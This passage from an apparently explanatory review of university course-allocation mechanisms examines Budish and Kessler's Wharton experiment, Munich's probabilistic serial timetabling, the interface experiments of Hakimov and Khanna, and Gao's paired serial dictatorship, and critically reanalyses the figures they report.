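The default course load matters too. Vassar recently raised it from 3.5 to 4 units. Students can choose any load from 3.5 to 4.9 units, but a student who doesn't change the default may now get half a unit more than before.

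### What auction research can add

Bichler and colleagues relate their work to research on combinatorial auctions, including studies by Adomavicius and co-authors, and note that assignment without money has received much less attention. Adomavicius and Gupta proposed showing bidders, for each package during an auction, the lowest bid that would currently win it and the level below which a bid has no chance of winning, even later in the auction.

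Bidders use such figures to respond to their rivals, whereas a student checking her list needs to know whether it matches her own preferences. Researchers can also measure the benefit of bidder support more easily, because they assign bidders' values in the laboratory but can't look up a student's true ranking. Feedback that improves bids may not help students find mistakes in a generated list.

The closest equivalent for students would be a forecast of which courses will fill up. Columbia Business School's *Course Match Overview* links to results from earlier terms. These results can help a student decide which fallbacks to check, but they may also lead her to rank a popular course lower because she doesn't expect to get it. Vassar tells students not to do this and to rank courses "by priority, not probability".

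## How accurately do people report through a small language?

A preview can help a student find mistakes in the ranking generated for her. Counting those mistakes is harder for a researcher, who would need to compare that ranking with the student's true one, which is not available.

Experimenters often avoid this problem by assigning preferences, which economists call induced preferences. They might tell a subject that the package {A, B} is worth $25 to her and pay her $25 if she gets it. Budish and Kessler explain why induced preferences are of little use for testing a reporting language. If the experimenter describes the preferences as course values and pair adjustments, subjects only have to copy them back. With any other description, subjects have to translate one artificial language into another. Neither task tests whether a student can turn what she wants from a semester into numbers.

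Budish and Kessler instead showed students two complete schedules at a time and asked which they preferred. They treated the answer as the truth and counted a contradiction whenever the ranking generated from the same student's report did not put the chosen schedule higher. The method assumes that a student can tell which of two schedules she likes better, even if she can't rank thousands of them.

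### The experiment at Wharton

In the week of 28 November 2011, 132 Wharton MBA students took part in eight sessions of 14 to 19 people. Each received a list of 25 real course sections for the coming spring, chosen to favour popular ones. Each section had three to five seats. The students were told to imagine that this was their last semester and that they needed five courses, which left roughly 50,000 possible schedules.

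Each group made schedules twice, once through A-CEEI and once through a shortened version of the auction Wharton used at the time. Half the sessions started with the auction. Students had 5,000 points to bid, and if a course had four seats, the four highest bidders got them and each spent points equal to the fifth-highest bid. Students could then buy and sell seats in three more rounds.

For A-CEEI, students had ten minutes to enter course values from 1 to 100 and any pair adjustments. Wharton's IT staff designed the interface, which included a button that showed the ten highest-scoring schedules. The instructions recommended giving values to at least twelve sections.

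Each student then compared up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which she preferred and whether slightly, moderately or strongly. The first and last questions both asked her to choose between her A-CEEI schedule and her auction schedule, with left and right swapped the second time. Up to twelve questions compared her schedule with ones that other people in the room had received from the same mechanism. The computer used only schedules worth at least half as much as her A-CEEI schedule according to her own report, since she was unlikely to envy anyone whose schedule was worth less to her. The remaining questions compared her A-CEEI schedule with those she would have received if her budget had been 10 or 30 per cent larger or smaller.

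Most of these pairs were therefore closer in value than two schedules drawn at random from the 50,000. This probably made the test harder, but it also focused the test on the part of the ranking that affects what students receive.

### How often the ranking was wrong

Budish and Kessler analysed 1,661 comparisons by 126 students. The rankings generated from the students' reports contradicted 15.6 per cent of their choices, whereas a random ranking would contradict about half. Contradictions were much rarer when the student had a strong preference. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the totals they report.

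| Strength of preference | Comparisons | Contradicted by the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 735 | 8% |
| Moderate | 665 | 17% |
| Slight | 261 | 33% |

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) reports that, overall, about 16 per cent of students preferred another schedule, but that figure is a share of comparisons. Three-quarters of the students had at least one contradiction.

Most contradictions were small. In half of them, the two schedules were no more than 38 points apart, about a third of the value of a favourite course. Only 2.4 per cent of all comparisons produced a contradiction of more than 100 points. But many of the pairs compared were less than 100 points apart and couldn't have produced a contradiction that large, so the percentage doesn't measure how reliable the ranking is when the gap is large.

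The questions about other people's schedules give a better idea of how accurate the reports were. Students preferred the other schedule about 40 per cent of the time when its reported value, relative to that of their own A-CEEI schedule, was in the top tenth. When its reported value was only about half that of their own, slightly under 10 per cent still preferred it. Contradictions were therefore much less common, but still occurred, when the difference in points was large.

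### How reliable were the choices?

Some of the contradictions may come from the students' choices rather than their reports. Of the 115 students who received different schedules from the two mechanisms, 17 changed their answer when asked the same question again at the end. They had no way to say that they liked both schedules equally, so some may have been indifferent.

If each answer had an independent 8 per cent chance of being a slip, about 15 per cent of students would change their answer when asked again, as they did here. If slips were equally common in all the comparisons, the generated ranking would have been wrong in roughly 9 per cent of them rather than 15.6 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because students may have remembered their first answer and other pairs may have been easier or harder to compare. Repeating a question also can't reveal a consistent mistake,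 such as choosing the schedule with a famous professor each time without noticing its long gap.

The choices also had no consequences. Wharton wouldn't let the experiment affect anyone's real timetable, and two randomly chosen students per session received $250 regardless of their answers. Budish and Kessler argue that carelessness would make the reports look less accurate than they are, since someone who answers at random contradicts her own ranking about half the time. Students who use Course Match for real courses also have more time and training, but they face up to 350 sections instead of 25, so their error rate could be higher or lower than the one in the laboratory.

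### Numbers were harder than order

The order of a student's course values is enough to compare some schedules. Suppose one schedule contains her first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The first schedule must have the higher total, whatever numbers she entered. Other comparisons depend on how much more she likes one course than another.

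Budish and Kessler left out comparisons affected by pair adjustments and divided the other 1,574 into those where the order of the numbers was enough and those that depended on their size. The 369 that depended on size were 21 percentage points more likely to produce a contradiction. Since the average contradiction rate was 15.8 per cent, this implies rates of about 32 per cent when size mattered and 11 per cent when order was enough.

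Part of the difference arises because schedules in the harder group tend to have similar totals. When Budish and Kessler controlled for the difference in points, the gap fell but remained large, at 15 percentage points. They concluded that students had real difficulty with cardinal values. Wharton responded by training students to think about the size of their numbers and, according to the paper, extending the preview well beyond ten schedules.

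Munich's students need to supply less of this information, because the university decides how many points a free day or a lunch break is worth. But the day weights are also cardinal. A student who gives Monday a 5 and Tuesday a 4 may only mean that she prefers Monday, while the formula values the same schedule a quarter more on Monday than on Tuesday.

### Few students adjusted pairs

With 25 sections, a student could have adjusted 300 pairs. Students made 1.08 adjustments on average, about half positive and half negative, and at least half of the students made none. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* takes this as a sign that students found the language mentally demanding, unless their preferences were close to a simple sum of course values. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ten minutes is also a short time to think about pairs after entering a dozen values.

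The adjustments students did make don't seem to have caused many mistakes. Contradictions were about four percentage points less common in the 87 comparisons the adjustments affected than in the others, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* also lists as a shortcoming that students gave values to only half the courses. The median student valued twelve sections, the minimum the instructions recommended. Some students may have had no interest in the other courses, while some may have stopped once they reached that minimum.

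Other contradictions may have come from preferences that the language can't easily express. Wharton's course allocation committee suggested that students like to have class every day from Monday to Thursday and no more than one 90-minute gap on any day. Budish and Kessler found that a contradiction was 15 percentage points more likely when only the schedule with fewer points had class on all four days. The result was statistically significant, but it rests on only 15 contradictions. When only the schedule with fewer points met the condition on gaps, the increase was about three percentage points and could easily have been chance.

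The first result is the opposite of the assumption behind Munich's formula, which rewards free days. If some Wharton students like to spread their classes out, the formula would serve them badly. A university that builds assumptions about timetables into its scoring rule needs to check them with its own students.

### Did the mistakes cancel the benefits?

Budish and Kessler also used the comparisons to test whether A-CEEI still gave students better schedules than the auction when its information about their preferences was imperfect. They ran each test twice, first with the students' direct choices and then with the rankings generated from their reports.

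| Result | Students, by direct choices | Students, by reports |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their A-CEEI schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred their auction schedule | 42 | 35 |
| Had no clear preference | 17 | 1 |
| Received the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Envied fewer people under A-CEEI | 40 | 35 |
| Envied fewer people under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| Envied nobody under either | 65 | 93 |
| Envied equally many under both | 4 | 0 |

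More students preferred the A-CEEI schedule in their direct choices, but the evidence is weak. If the two mechanisms were equally good, A-CEEI would lead by at least this much about 9 per cent of the time, and one or the other would do so about 19 per cent of the time. The results by session are clearer, since A-CEEI won the majority in six of the eight sessions and tied in the other two. The evidence for a difference in envy is also stronger, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

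Students themselves didn't notice much difference. When asked which system had given them the better schedule, on a scale from 1 (the auction) to 7 (A-CEEI), they answered 3.9 on average. They also said they understood A-CEEI less well, and some described it as a black box.

According to the reports, A-CEEI led by 44 students on schedule quality, compared with 14 according to the direct choices. On envy, it led by 31 according to the reports and 17 according to the choices. Budish and Kessler conclude that students reported accurately enough for A-CEEI to do better than the auction, but that reporting mistakes reduced its advantage considerably.

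The difference between the two columns probably overstates the harm. If a student enters too high a value for a course, A-CEEI is more likely to give it to her, and her reported values then exaggerate how much she likes her schedule. Her auction schedule doesn't have this advantage, because the auction never uses those values. Careless answers to the comparison questions also push the direct choices towards an even split. Budish and Kessler therefore treat the reported figures as an upper limit on what A-CEEI could achieve with better reporting.

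The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt A-CEEI. In 2017, six years after the sessions, Wharton transferred the software to a new company called Cognomos, which sells Course Match to other schools. The paper discloses that Budish became a director of Cognomos when it was founded and owns a stake in it. Wharton had no right to review the study before publication.

### Wharton's first year

Wharton began using Course Match in autumn 2013. Its annual student survey used a seven-point scale, and Budish and colleagues report the share of students who chose one of the top two ratings. Between the last year of the auction and the first year of Course Match, the share who rated the system as effective rose from 24 to 53 per cent. The share who thought it allocated classes fairly rose from 28 to 65 per cent, and the share satisfied with their schedule rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

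The auction's last year was an unusually bad baseline, because its effectiveness rating had fallen from 43 per cent in 2010 and 2011 to 34 per cent in 2012 and 24 per cent in 2013. Course Match's rating was 29 points higher than the auction's in 2013, but ten points higher than the auction's in 2010. The questions about fairness and satisfaction were first asked in 2013, so nobody knows whether those ratings had also been falling.

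Popular courses were also spread more evenly. In the last autumn of the auction, 32 per cent of second-year students got none of the twenty most expensive courses and 5 per cent got three or more. A year later, the figures were 13 per cent and zero. But equal budgets make it hard for anyone to buy several expensive courses, so this change could have happened even if students had reported their preferences carelessly.

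These figures can't show how well the reporting language works, because Wharton changed the mechanism, the interface and the language at the same time, and also gave students new training and presentations. Students no longer had to guess what others would bid, which might have pleased them even if they reported their course values inaccurately. A student may also be satisfied with her schedule without knowing that a more accurate report would have got her a better one.

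Budish and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence about the quality of the language. They argue that satisfaction would probably not be so high if students couldn't use it. High satisfaction makes a complete failure unlikely, but students could still be making mistakes as large as those found in the laboratory.

Researchers could have learned more by asking students for their true preferences while the auction was still running, then calculating what A-CEEI would have given them. Wharton declined such a survey because it feared confusing students who were bidding strategically.

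### Compact interfaces against a full list

In a more recent experiment, *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2025) compared several interfaces for reporting the same preferences. They tested 810 students at Wuhan University in groups of 27. Each student needed one place at an imaginary university, and there were 27 programs with one place each. Each program combined one of three universities, fields and tuition levels. Two of the interfaces generated a ranking of all 27 programs from a few answers, much as Munich does with timetables, although this isn't combinatorial assignment because each student receives a single item.

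The experiment used induced preferences. Hakimov and Khanna knew of Budish and Kessler's objection but wanted to control how complicated the preferences were. In each of twelve rounds, a subject received a formula that gave every program a score, along with an on-screen calculator. There were three kinds of formula:

- **Lexicographic:** the university matters most, then the field, then tuition. Any program at a better university beats every program at a worse one.
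- **Separable:** the score is a sum in which all three attributes have similar weights, so a better field can make up for a worse university.
- **Interacting:** the effect of tuition on the score also depends on the university.

The results for the third kind need some caution. In the printed formula, the interaction has a coefficient between −5 and 5. With a coefficient of 1, it adds 300,000 points for full tuition at the best university, while the university's prestige adds at most 24,000. Subjects would then prefer higher tuition at every university. The formula also conflicts with a footnote, in which tuition interacts with the field rather than the university. Either the software used a different formula, or many subjects had much stranger preferences than the paper describes.

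Hakimov and Khanna placed 162 subjects in each of five versions of the task. In one, no programs were assigned, and subjects ranked all 27 and earned more the closer their list was to the true ranking. In the other four, a serial dictatorship assigned the programs in order of exam marks, which the computer drew at random. Subjects in these versions earned 160 yuan for receiving their true favourite and 5 yuan less for each step down the true ranking.

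One of these four groups also ranked all 27 programs. Another ranked only the three universities, the three fields and the three tuition levels, and the computer sorted the programs by university, then field, then tuition. The third group ranked the same nine items but also gave each attribute a weight from 0 to 100. The last group submitted no ranking, and each subject in it picked one of the remaining programs when her turn came.

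The weights can't reproduce any of the separable rankings in the experiment. The three universities are worth 600, 500 and 200 points before weighting, and the fields 700, 500 and 300. Going from the best university to the second loses fewer points than going down one field, but going from the second to the third loses more. The interface subtracts the same amount for each step down in university, so its university weight would have to be both smaller and larger than its field weight. Asking for a separate value for each university, field and tuition level, as Wharton does for courses, would solve this problem with nine numbers. Hakimov and Khanna didn't test that interface.

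The table below shows how often subjects got the best program still available at their turn, according to their true preferences. For the group without an assignment, Hakimov and Khanna simulated one with random turn orders. The last column shows the share of all pairs of programs that were ranked in the wrong order.

| Task | Lexicographic | Separable | Interacting | Pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
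| Rank 27 programs, paid for accuracy | 92% | 68% | 70% | 11% |
| Rank 27 programs | 64% | 50% | 54% | 37% |
| Rank attributes | 65% | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Rank and weight attributes | 58% | 47% | 45% | 42% |
| Pick when called | 92% | 86% | 75% | – |

Neither compact interface was significantly more accurate than the full list for any kind of preference. Ranking the attributes came closest, leading by one or two percentage points with lexicographic preferences, which it can represent perfectly, but that lead could easily be chance. It was clearly less accurate than the full list with separable preferences. Adding weights lowered accuracy for lexicographic preferences, which don't need them, and raised it for the other two kinds.

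### Why did the short reports go wrong?

The limits of the compact languages explain only part of these errors. With separable preferences, subjects who ranked the attributes put half of all pairs in the wrong order, no better than a random list. If the three attributes have equal weights, a subject who ranks the universities, fields and tuition levels correctly gets only about 23 per cent of pairs wrong. Someone who can also set weights can do at least as well, because weights of 100, 10 and 1 produce the same list. With lexicographic preferences, correct answers would give no errors, but subjects still got 20 per cent of pairs wrong.

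Many subjects must therefore have ranked the attributes incorrectly. Hakimov and Khanna think people misunderstood the incentives. In a serial dictatorship, nobody can gain by lying, but a subject with a mediocre mark might move the best university down because she doesn't expect to get in. In a full list, she can move its programs down one at a time, but if she ranks attributes, moving the university down lowers all nine of its programs.

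The two groups that ranked all 27 programs provide some support for this explanation. They had the same task and the same kinds of preferences, yet the group paid for accuracy made far fewer mistakes. In the group whose lists determined an assignment, subjects with marks from 31 to 70 got their best available program 44 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for those with marks above 90.

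But the groups also had different incentives to be careful. A subject paid for accuracy earned money for every pair she put in the right order. In the assignment, a subject with the highest mark only had to find her favourite, and for anyone else a mistake might cost 5 or 10 yuan or nothing. So some subjects may have ordered their lists carelessly without trying to outsmart the mechanism.

No group used a compact interface while being paid for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how accurately people answer a few questions about attributes when they have no reason to think about their chances.

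The mistakes also reduced earnings by less than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Compared with the best possible assignment, total earnings were 8.8 per cent lower with the full list, 9.1 per cent lower with ranking attributes, and 8.6 per cent lower with weights added. For separable preferences, the losses were slightly smaller with both compact interfaces than with the full list. Subjects using them got their best available program less often, but when they missed it they tended to get something nearly as good.

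Hakimov and Khanna recommend a full list over these compact interfaces when participants have to report in advance. That advice is reasonable when subjects have eight minutes to rank 27 programs. It doesn't apply to Munich, where a student would need hours to rank her timetables by hand, so the realistic alternative to a compact interface is a short list. Munich also lets students inspect and reorder the top of the generated ranking, and Hakimov and Khanna don't describe any such preview.

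Subjects did best when they picked a program when called, losing only 1.9 per cent of earnings. They were even more accurate overall than the group paid to rank programs accurately, mainly because most of them had fewer programs to choose from. When more than 25 programs were left, they picked their favourite less reliably than the paid group ranked it first. FCFS gives students a similar task, but BPS and A-CEEI can't work this way because they require rankings in advance.

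## Was the full ranking worth collecting in Munich?

FCFS needs no ranking, because students choose from whatever seats are left. Munich collects one so that it can use BPS, which divides students' chances more evenly. Whether the ranking was worth collecting depends partly on how different the assignments would have been without it.

In the summer term of 2017, 1,415 students submitted at least one package and competed for places in 67 tutor groups. In the winter of 2017–18, there were 1,736 students and 66 groups. Another 24 students in the summer and 42 in the winter submitted empty lists. Merting also gives results for the winter of 2018–19, when 1,683 students competed for places in 68 groups.

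### BPS and FCFS on the same reports

The university couldn't assign the same seats twice, so Bichler and colleagues simulated FCFS by running BRSD on the rankings that students had submitted for BPS. They did up to a million runs, each with a new random order.

| | Summer 2017: BPS | BRSD | Winter 2017–18: BPS | BRSD | Winter 2018–19: BPS | BRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get a package, on average | 1,086.6 | 1,085.8 | 1,603.0 | 1,600.8 | 1,549.1 | 1,548.7 |
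| Get their first choice | 54.2% | 54.0% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 67.8% | 67.7% |
| Get one of their top ten | 72.7% | 72.6% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Published expected rank | 2.202 | 2.208 | 1.974 | 1.979 | 2.552 | 2.567 |

BPS did slightly better in every row. In the winter of 2017–18, it gave a package to about two more students out of 1,736, and a first choice to two or three more.

The published expected rank seems to count a student who gets nothing as rank 0. In the summer, 76.8 per cent of students could expect a package, and 72.7 per cent could expect one from their top ten. If the published summer figure of 2.2 were the average among students who got a package, the 4 per cent with a package outside their top ten would have an average rank of about 9, but their ranks must be at least 11. The average ranks are 2.9 in the summer and 2.1 and 2.8 in the two winters when students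 who got nothing are left out. BPS and BRSD are still almost equal after this correction.

In Bichler and colleagues' summer figures, BRSD did better than BPS on one measure, the area under the rank profile, although they write that BPS "dominates BRSD on all metrics". To calculate this area, they take the share of students who get their first choice, then the share who get their first or second, and so on down to rank R, and average these R shares. A larger area is better. BRSD had an area of 0.751 and BPS had 0.747. BRSD's lead was larger in Merting's figures for the winter of 2018–19, at 0.896 against 0.881.

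These leads probably come from an inconsistency in the calculation. A student who gets her kth choice counts towards R − k + 1 of the R shares, so

area = m − (E − m)/R

where m is the share of students who get a package and E is the published expected rank. Solving for R gives 70 for BPS and 87 for BRSD in the summer, and 41 and 67 in the winter of 2018–19. Averaging over more ranks increases the area, because the shares at the end of the list are the highest. Over 87 ranks, BPS would have had a summer area of 0.7514, slightly more than BRSD's 0.7508. Merting also reports results from only 1,000 simulated orders. In each of these two terms, the BRSD area then fits the same R as the BPS area (70 in the summer and 41 in the winter of 2018–19), and BPS is ahead. Among a million orders, there were probably a few in which somebody ended up further down her list.

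Bichler and colleagues also compared each student's two lotteries. In the summer, the BPS lottery stochastically dominated the BRSD lottery for 636 students, and the reverse was true for 96. For the other 683, the lotteries were equal or impossible to compare. The winter numbers were 754, 120 and 862.

Many of these differences must be tiny, because a more precise simulation changed the counts considerably. Bichler and colleagues found that 299 students in the winter did better under BRSD when they simulated 1,000 orders, but only 120 did when they simulated a million. They also calculated that if every student drew one package from each lottery, on average only 3.4 more students out of 1,736 would prefer their BPS package than would prefer their BRSD package.

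### How much envy was there?

The two mechanisms differed most in envy. A student envies another if, by the first student's own ranking, the other's chances dominate theirs. Under BRSD, 381 students envied someone in the summer, 451 in the following winter and 491 in the winter of 2018–19. Under BPS no one did, as the theory predicts.

By a stricter standard, a student is free of envy only if her chances are at least as good as everyone else's at every point on her list. Under BRSD, 1,064 students in the summer and 1,202 in the winter did not meet this standard. Some of them might still have preferred their own lottery, because many lotteries can't be compared by rank alone.

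These counts don't measure how much worse off the students were. A student with a 74.00 per cent chance of her favourite package can count as envious just because another student has a 74.01 per cent chance of it.

Some of the envy may come from the simulation. Two students with identical lists have the same chances under BRSD, but over a million random orders, one will almost certainly get her first choice a few times more often than the other. The papers don't mention any allowance for such differences. This could explain why the winter count rose from 427 to 451 when the researchers used a million orders instead of 1,000, since exact ties become rarer as the number of orders grows. In the winter of 2018–19, the count rose from 395 to 491.

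### Turning the chances into timetables

BPS calculated everyone's chances in less than half a second. Finding a lottery over actual timetables took six minutes in the summer and about half an hour in each winter.

This lottery may overfill some groups by up to three people each. Bichler and colleagues report that, on average, a summer draw put one extra person in 5.4 of the 67 groups, two in 0.6 and three in 0.07, or about seven extra places in total. They had warned the course organisers beforehand, and nobody objected.

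A university with strict limits could tell the program that each group has fewer seats than it really does. Subtracting three seats per group would always be enough. Bichler and colleagues think subtracting one should make an overfilled group unlikely. That is true of any single group, since only about one in a hundred was over its limit by two or more. But if the pattern stayed the same, a draw would still overfill an average of 0.7 groups across the whole timetable. A larger margin would prevent this but leave more seats empty.

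The draw also affects how many students get a package. The summer average was 1,087, but some possible draws gave packages to more than 1,150 students. Among these draws, the packages tended to be lower-ranked when more students got one.

### Why were the results so close?

BRSD works as if each student had a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If her favourite group fills up at time 0.6, she has a 60 per cent chance of arriving early enough to get it. Under BPS, she eats from that group until it runs out, so if that also happens at time 0.6, her chance is again 60 per cent.

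The results differ when a group can fill up much earlier or later depending on who arrives first. Suppose four students each need a seat in one of four groups, and each group has one seat. Two students rank the groups Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. The other two rank them Tuesday, Monday, Thursday, Wednesday. Under BPS, each student has a 1/2 chance of her first choice and a 1/2 chance of her third.

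Under BRSD, her chance of her first choice is only 5/12. If the two students who prefer Monday come first in the order, the second of them takes Tuesday, which is the first choice of the other two. The same happens with the days reversed. Before the draw, all four students would gain by trading their chance of their second choice for a higher chance of their first.

Such accidents matter less when there are many seats, because each group then fills up at about the same time whatever the order. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Che and Kojima that the two mechanisms give the same chances in the limit as the number of copies of each item grows. The theorem covers people who receive one item each, but the Munich figures suggest that the mechanisms also give similar results for small packages.

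Bichler and colleagues add that rankings don't show how strongly students feel. If two students want the same seat and only one cares much about it, the average rank is the same whoever gets it. This limitation is unlikely to hide an advantage of BPS, because BPS doesn't take the strength of preferences into account either.

FCFS had also done well in 2014, when Diebold and colleagues compared it with deferred acceptance, a method in which students apply to courses and the courses keep the applicants with the highest priority. On average, FCFS put students in courses they had ranked lower, but it found places for considerably more of them.

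Real FCFS could work better or worse than the simulation. The simulated students instantly found the best remaining package on a complete list, whereas real students have to build a timetable while others take the seats. But real students can act on preferences that the scoring rule leaves out, such as a favourite tutor. Bichler and colleagues note another possible bias, in favour of BPS, because some students may not have ranked packages honestly.

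### How much of the ranking mattered?

In both the summer of 2017 and the following winter, about 57 students could expect a package from below their top ten. These packages had an average rank of about 22 in the summer and 21 in the winter. The values of R suggest that BPS went no further than rank 70 in the summer and rank 31 in the winter. If students had submitted only the top ten packages from their generated lists, most of these students would probably have received nothing, although other students could have used some of the seats.

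That is a small benefit for a list of 200 packages, but the program writes the list, so the extra 190 packages take up a student's time only if she decides to check them.

The number of students who got nothing changed much more between terms than between mechanisms. In the summer, about 328 students, or 23 per cent, could expect no package under BPS, and BRSD would have left out almost exactly as many. The next winter, the number under BPS fell to about 133, or 8 per cent. Students had to drag packages into place in the summer but could accept the generated list with one click in the winter, so longer lists may have reduced the missing bids problem. But the classes and the students' other commitments also changed, and the published results don't include the length of each student's list.

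The number of seats is also puzzling. If each tutor group held about thirty people, the 66 winter groups had roughly 2,000 places, but giving four groups to each of 1,603 students would take more than 6,400. Either the groups were much larger, or many students needed only one or two groups. If many needed only one or two, they had far fewer packages to rank than the largest figures suggest, and the results are weaker evidence of how the mechanisms would compare for larger packages.

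### Why good ranks don't validate the formula

In these statistics, a student gets her "first choice" if she is assigned the package at the top of her submitted list. Since the scoring rule produced most of that list, the share of students who get their first choice can be high even if the rule's ranking didn't match what they wanted.

A bad formula can even improve the statistics. Suppose thirty students all want the same Monday timetable, but there is room for only ten students on Monday, ten on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday. If the rankings are accurate, only a third of the students can get their first choice.

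Suppose a faulty formula puts Monday first for ten students, Tuesday first for another ten and Wednesday first for the rest. All thirty get the package at the top of their lists, so the share of first choices rises from 33 to 100 per cent, but still only ten students have the timetable they wanted.

Leaving hours blank can have a similar effect. If a student marks so few hours that only three packages fit, she can't get anything ranked lower than third. Her short list also makes her more likely to get nothing, but if that happens, an average over only the students who got a package leaves her out.

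The university could test the formula by showing students pairs of timetables and asking which they prefer, as Budish and Kessler did at Wharton. The closest thing to such a test in the published Munich results is a survey.

### What students thought

Of the 1,736 students, 169 answered the survey from the winter of 2017–18, in which they rated eleven statements on a five-point scale. The table leaves out those who chose the midpoint.

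| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting my available times was no problem | 70% | 18% |
| Ranking the generated packages was easy | 53% | 28% |
| The instructions were sufficient | 63% | 19% |
| The generated packages met my expectations | 66% | 24% |
| I could express my preferences well | 67% | 19% |
| The system assigns packages fairly | 60% | 22% |
| I am satisfied with my result | 62% | 28% |
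| I felt in control of my schedule | 48% | 39% |
| I reported my preferences truthfully | 86% | 10% |
| I strategically hid some of my favourite times | 10% | 82% |
| I strategically hid some of my least favourite times | 28% | 56% |

Two-thirds of the respondents thought they could express their preferences well, which is some evidence for the scoring rule. But they were judging the whole system, including the hours they had marked and any changes they had made by hand.

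Satisfaction was lower than the rank statistics suggest. About 74 per cent of all students could expect the package at the top of their list, but only 62 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their assignment. Bichler and colleagues suspect that unhappy students were more likely to respond. Some students may also have received their top-ranked package and disliked it. Comparing each respondent's answers with her assignment would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include this comparison.

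Some students had a different idea of fairness from the researchers. They thought it fair that students could improve their chances under FCFS by registering early, since this rewarded those who cared more about their timetable. Registering early no longer helps under BPS.

Students may have hidden unpopular times to influence the result, but Bichler and colleagues also suggest that some may simply have wanted a shorter list, since marking many hours produces a very long one. Either way, they gave up fallbacks they might have accepted.

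In the survey, 106 students (62.7 per cent) preferred BPS and 63 preferred FCFS. The respondents had used FCFS in other semesters, so they could compare the two from experience. Some critics disliked their assignment, and others disliked the work of ranking packages. The university had introduced BPS because many students were unhappy with FCFS, so a majority for the new system is not surprising. It is also unclear from the vote whether students liked BPS itself or the tool that put their timetables together.

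*Randomized Scheduling Mechanisms*, the 2021 journal article that followed, adds a laboratory experiment to the field results. According to Gao (2025), in *Paired Course and Dorm Allocation*, the article's findings are much like the earlier results, with BPS generally doing slightly better than BRSD. Gao adds that participants in experiments took advantage of the fact that BPS isn't strategy-proof.

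The university nevertheless kept the system permanently. Organisers evidently found it workable, and students no longer had to race for seats. The decision doesn't settle whether BPS was necessary, because the university could have used the same generated rankings with BRSD.

### The case for choosing from what is left

Gao argues that a university shouldn't collect rankings of packages at all. If students choose one after another from the remaining seats, a student doesn't have to work out what she would want in every other situation. She also has no reason to choose strategically, because she can see what is available and take what she likes best. In Hakimov and Khanna's experiment, subjects who chose this way got better results than those who submitted rankings in advance.

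Gao uses Stanford University's economics courses in autumn 2024 to show how quickly rankings grow. There were 14 courses outside the core, so a student who wanted three of them had 364 possible combinations. Gao considers even this too many to rank. At five seconds each, ranking them would take half an hour, without counting courses from other departments.

A program could shorten the list by excluding combinations with overlapping classes. Gao objects that students often enrol in overlapping classes on purpose, because they can skip one and watch the recordings or read the lecture notes. Excluding every overlap would therefore remove some timetables students want.

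Munich avoids part of this problem by letting students untick lectures they don't plan to attend, but it still excludes any two tutor groups that overlap. That rule makes more sense for small weekly classes than for recorded lectures, but it would prevent a student from attending two overlapping groups in alternate weeks.

Choosing in turn also has practical problems. If 1,736 students chose one at a time and each had two minutes, the process would take about 58 hours. Universities can give many students the same starting time, but the students in each batch then race to choose first. A student also has to be free when her turn comes.

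Munich's scoring rule could make live choice easier. When a student's turn came, the program could use her settings to sort the packages still available, and she could pick one of the first few or search for a particular group. A mistake in the formula would do less harm because she would make the final choice herself. She would lose the envy-free chances that BPS offers, but judging by Munich's figures, her chances of getting a highly ranked package would be almost the same.

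### Pairing courses with dormitories

Many universities use two separate random orders, one for choosing courses and one for choosing dormitory rooms. Gao proposes linking them in a mechanism called paired serial dictatorship. Each student reports how much she cares about her courses compared with her dormitory, for example on a scale from one to ten. A higher number gives her an earlier turn for courses and a later turn for dormitories. A random draw decides the order among students who report the same number.

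Gao's example has two students, Chris and Doug, a good and a bad course, and a good and a bad dormitory. Each option has one place. Chris values the good course at 10 points and the good dormitory at 1, and Doug values them the other way round. If courses and dormitories are assigned by two independent random orders, each student gets 5.5 points on average. A quarter of the time, Chris gets the good dormitory and Doug the good course, and both would rather swap.

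If Chris and Doug each say which market they care about more and choose first there, each gets 10 points. Neither can gain by lying. If Chris claimed to care more about dormitories, he would get 5.5 points on average instead of 10 when Doug answers honestly, and 1 instead of 5.5 when Doug also lies.

With more options, students may have a reason to adjust their answers. Someone who loves her courses but knows that few others want them can report a low number, still get the courses, and choose her dormitory earlier. She then has to guess how popular the courses will be. The mechanism may also achieve nothing, because if everyone wants one dormitory far more than anything else, they all report the lowest number and the order is random again.

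Gao also simulated 1,000 students who each chose up to four of 40 courses and one of ten dormitories. Of these students, 917 could expect a better result than with two independent orders, and the average gain was 3.2 per cent. The standard deviation of a student's result fell by 57 per cent on average, so luck mattered less. When students reported whether they cared more about courses or dormitories without considering the competition, the average gain was 4.5 per cent, but only 869 students benefited. The simulated students valued each course separately, so the simulation doesn't test how well the mechanism works for people who care how their courses fit together.

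Gao proves that no student would prefer another's chances to her own, because she could have reported the same number as the other student. The proof assumes a market so large that one student's choices don't affect anyone else. The same argument also applies to independent random orders, which suggests that the envy found under BRSD in Munich should shrink in larger markets.

It doesn't prevent very unequal results after the draw. *Pareto optimal matchings of students to courses in the presence of prerequisites* (2016) identifies this as the difficulty with serial dictatorship, and Kornbluth and Kushnir warn that using a single order for all courses can cause significant envy.

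This is less of a danger in Munich, because a student can take only one tutor group per class. The first student to choose may get the best hour in every class, but she can't leave anyone without a group by taking several.

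## Can a system learn the ranking from a few questions or a written description?

Munich's formula gives every student 30 points for a free day, including those who would rather come in every day. The university set that number before hearing from any of them. A program could instead start with fewer assumptions and use each student's answers to work out what a course or a free day is worth to her. This could serve students with unusual preferences better, but every question takes up a student's time, and a program that assumes less can infer less from each answer.

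Much of the early research on this trade-off is about auctions. The auctioneer's program asks bidders questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and stops once it has enough information to divide the items.

### Value, order and demand queries

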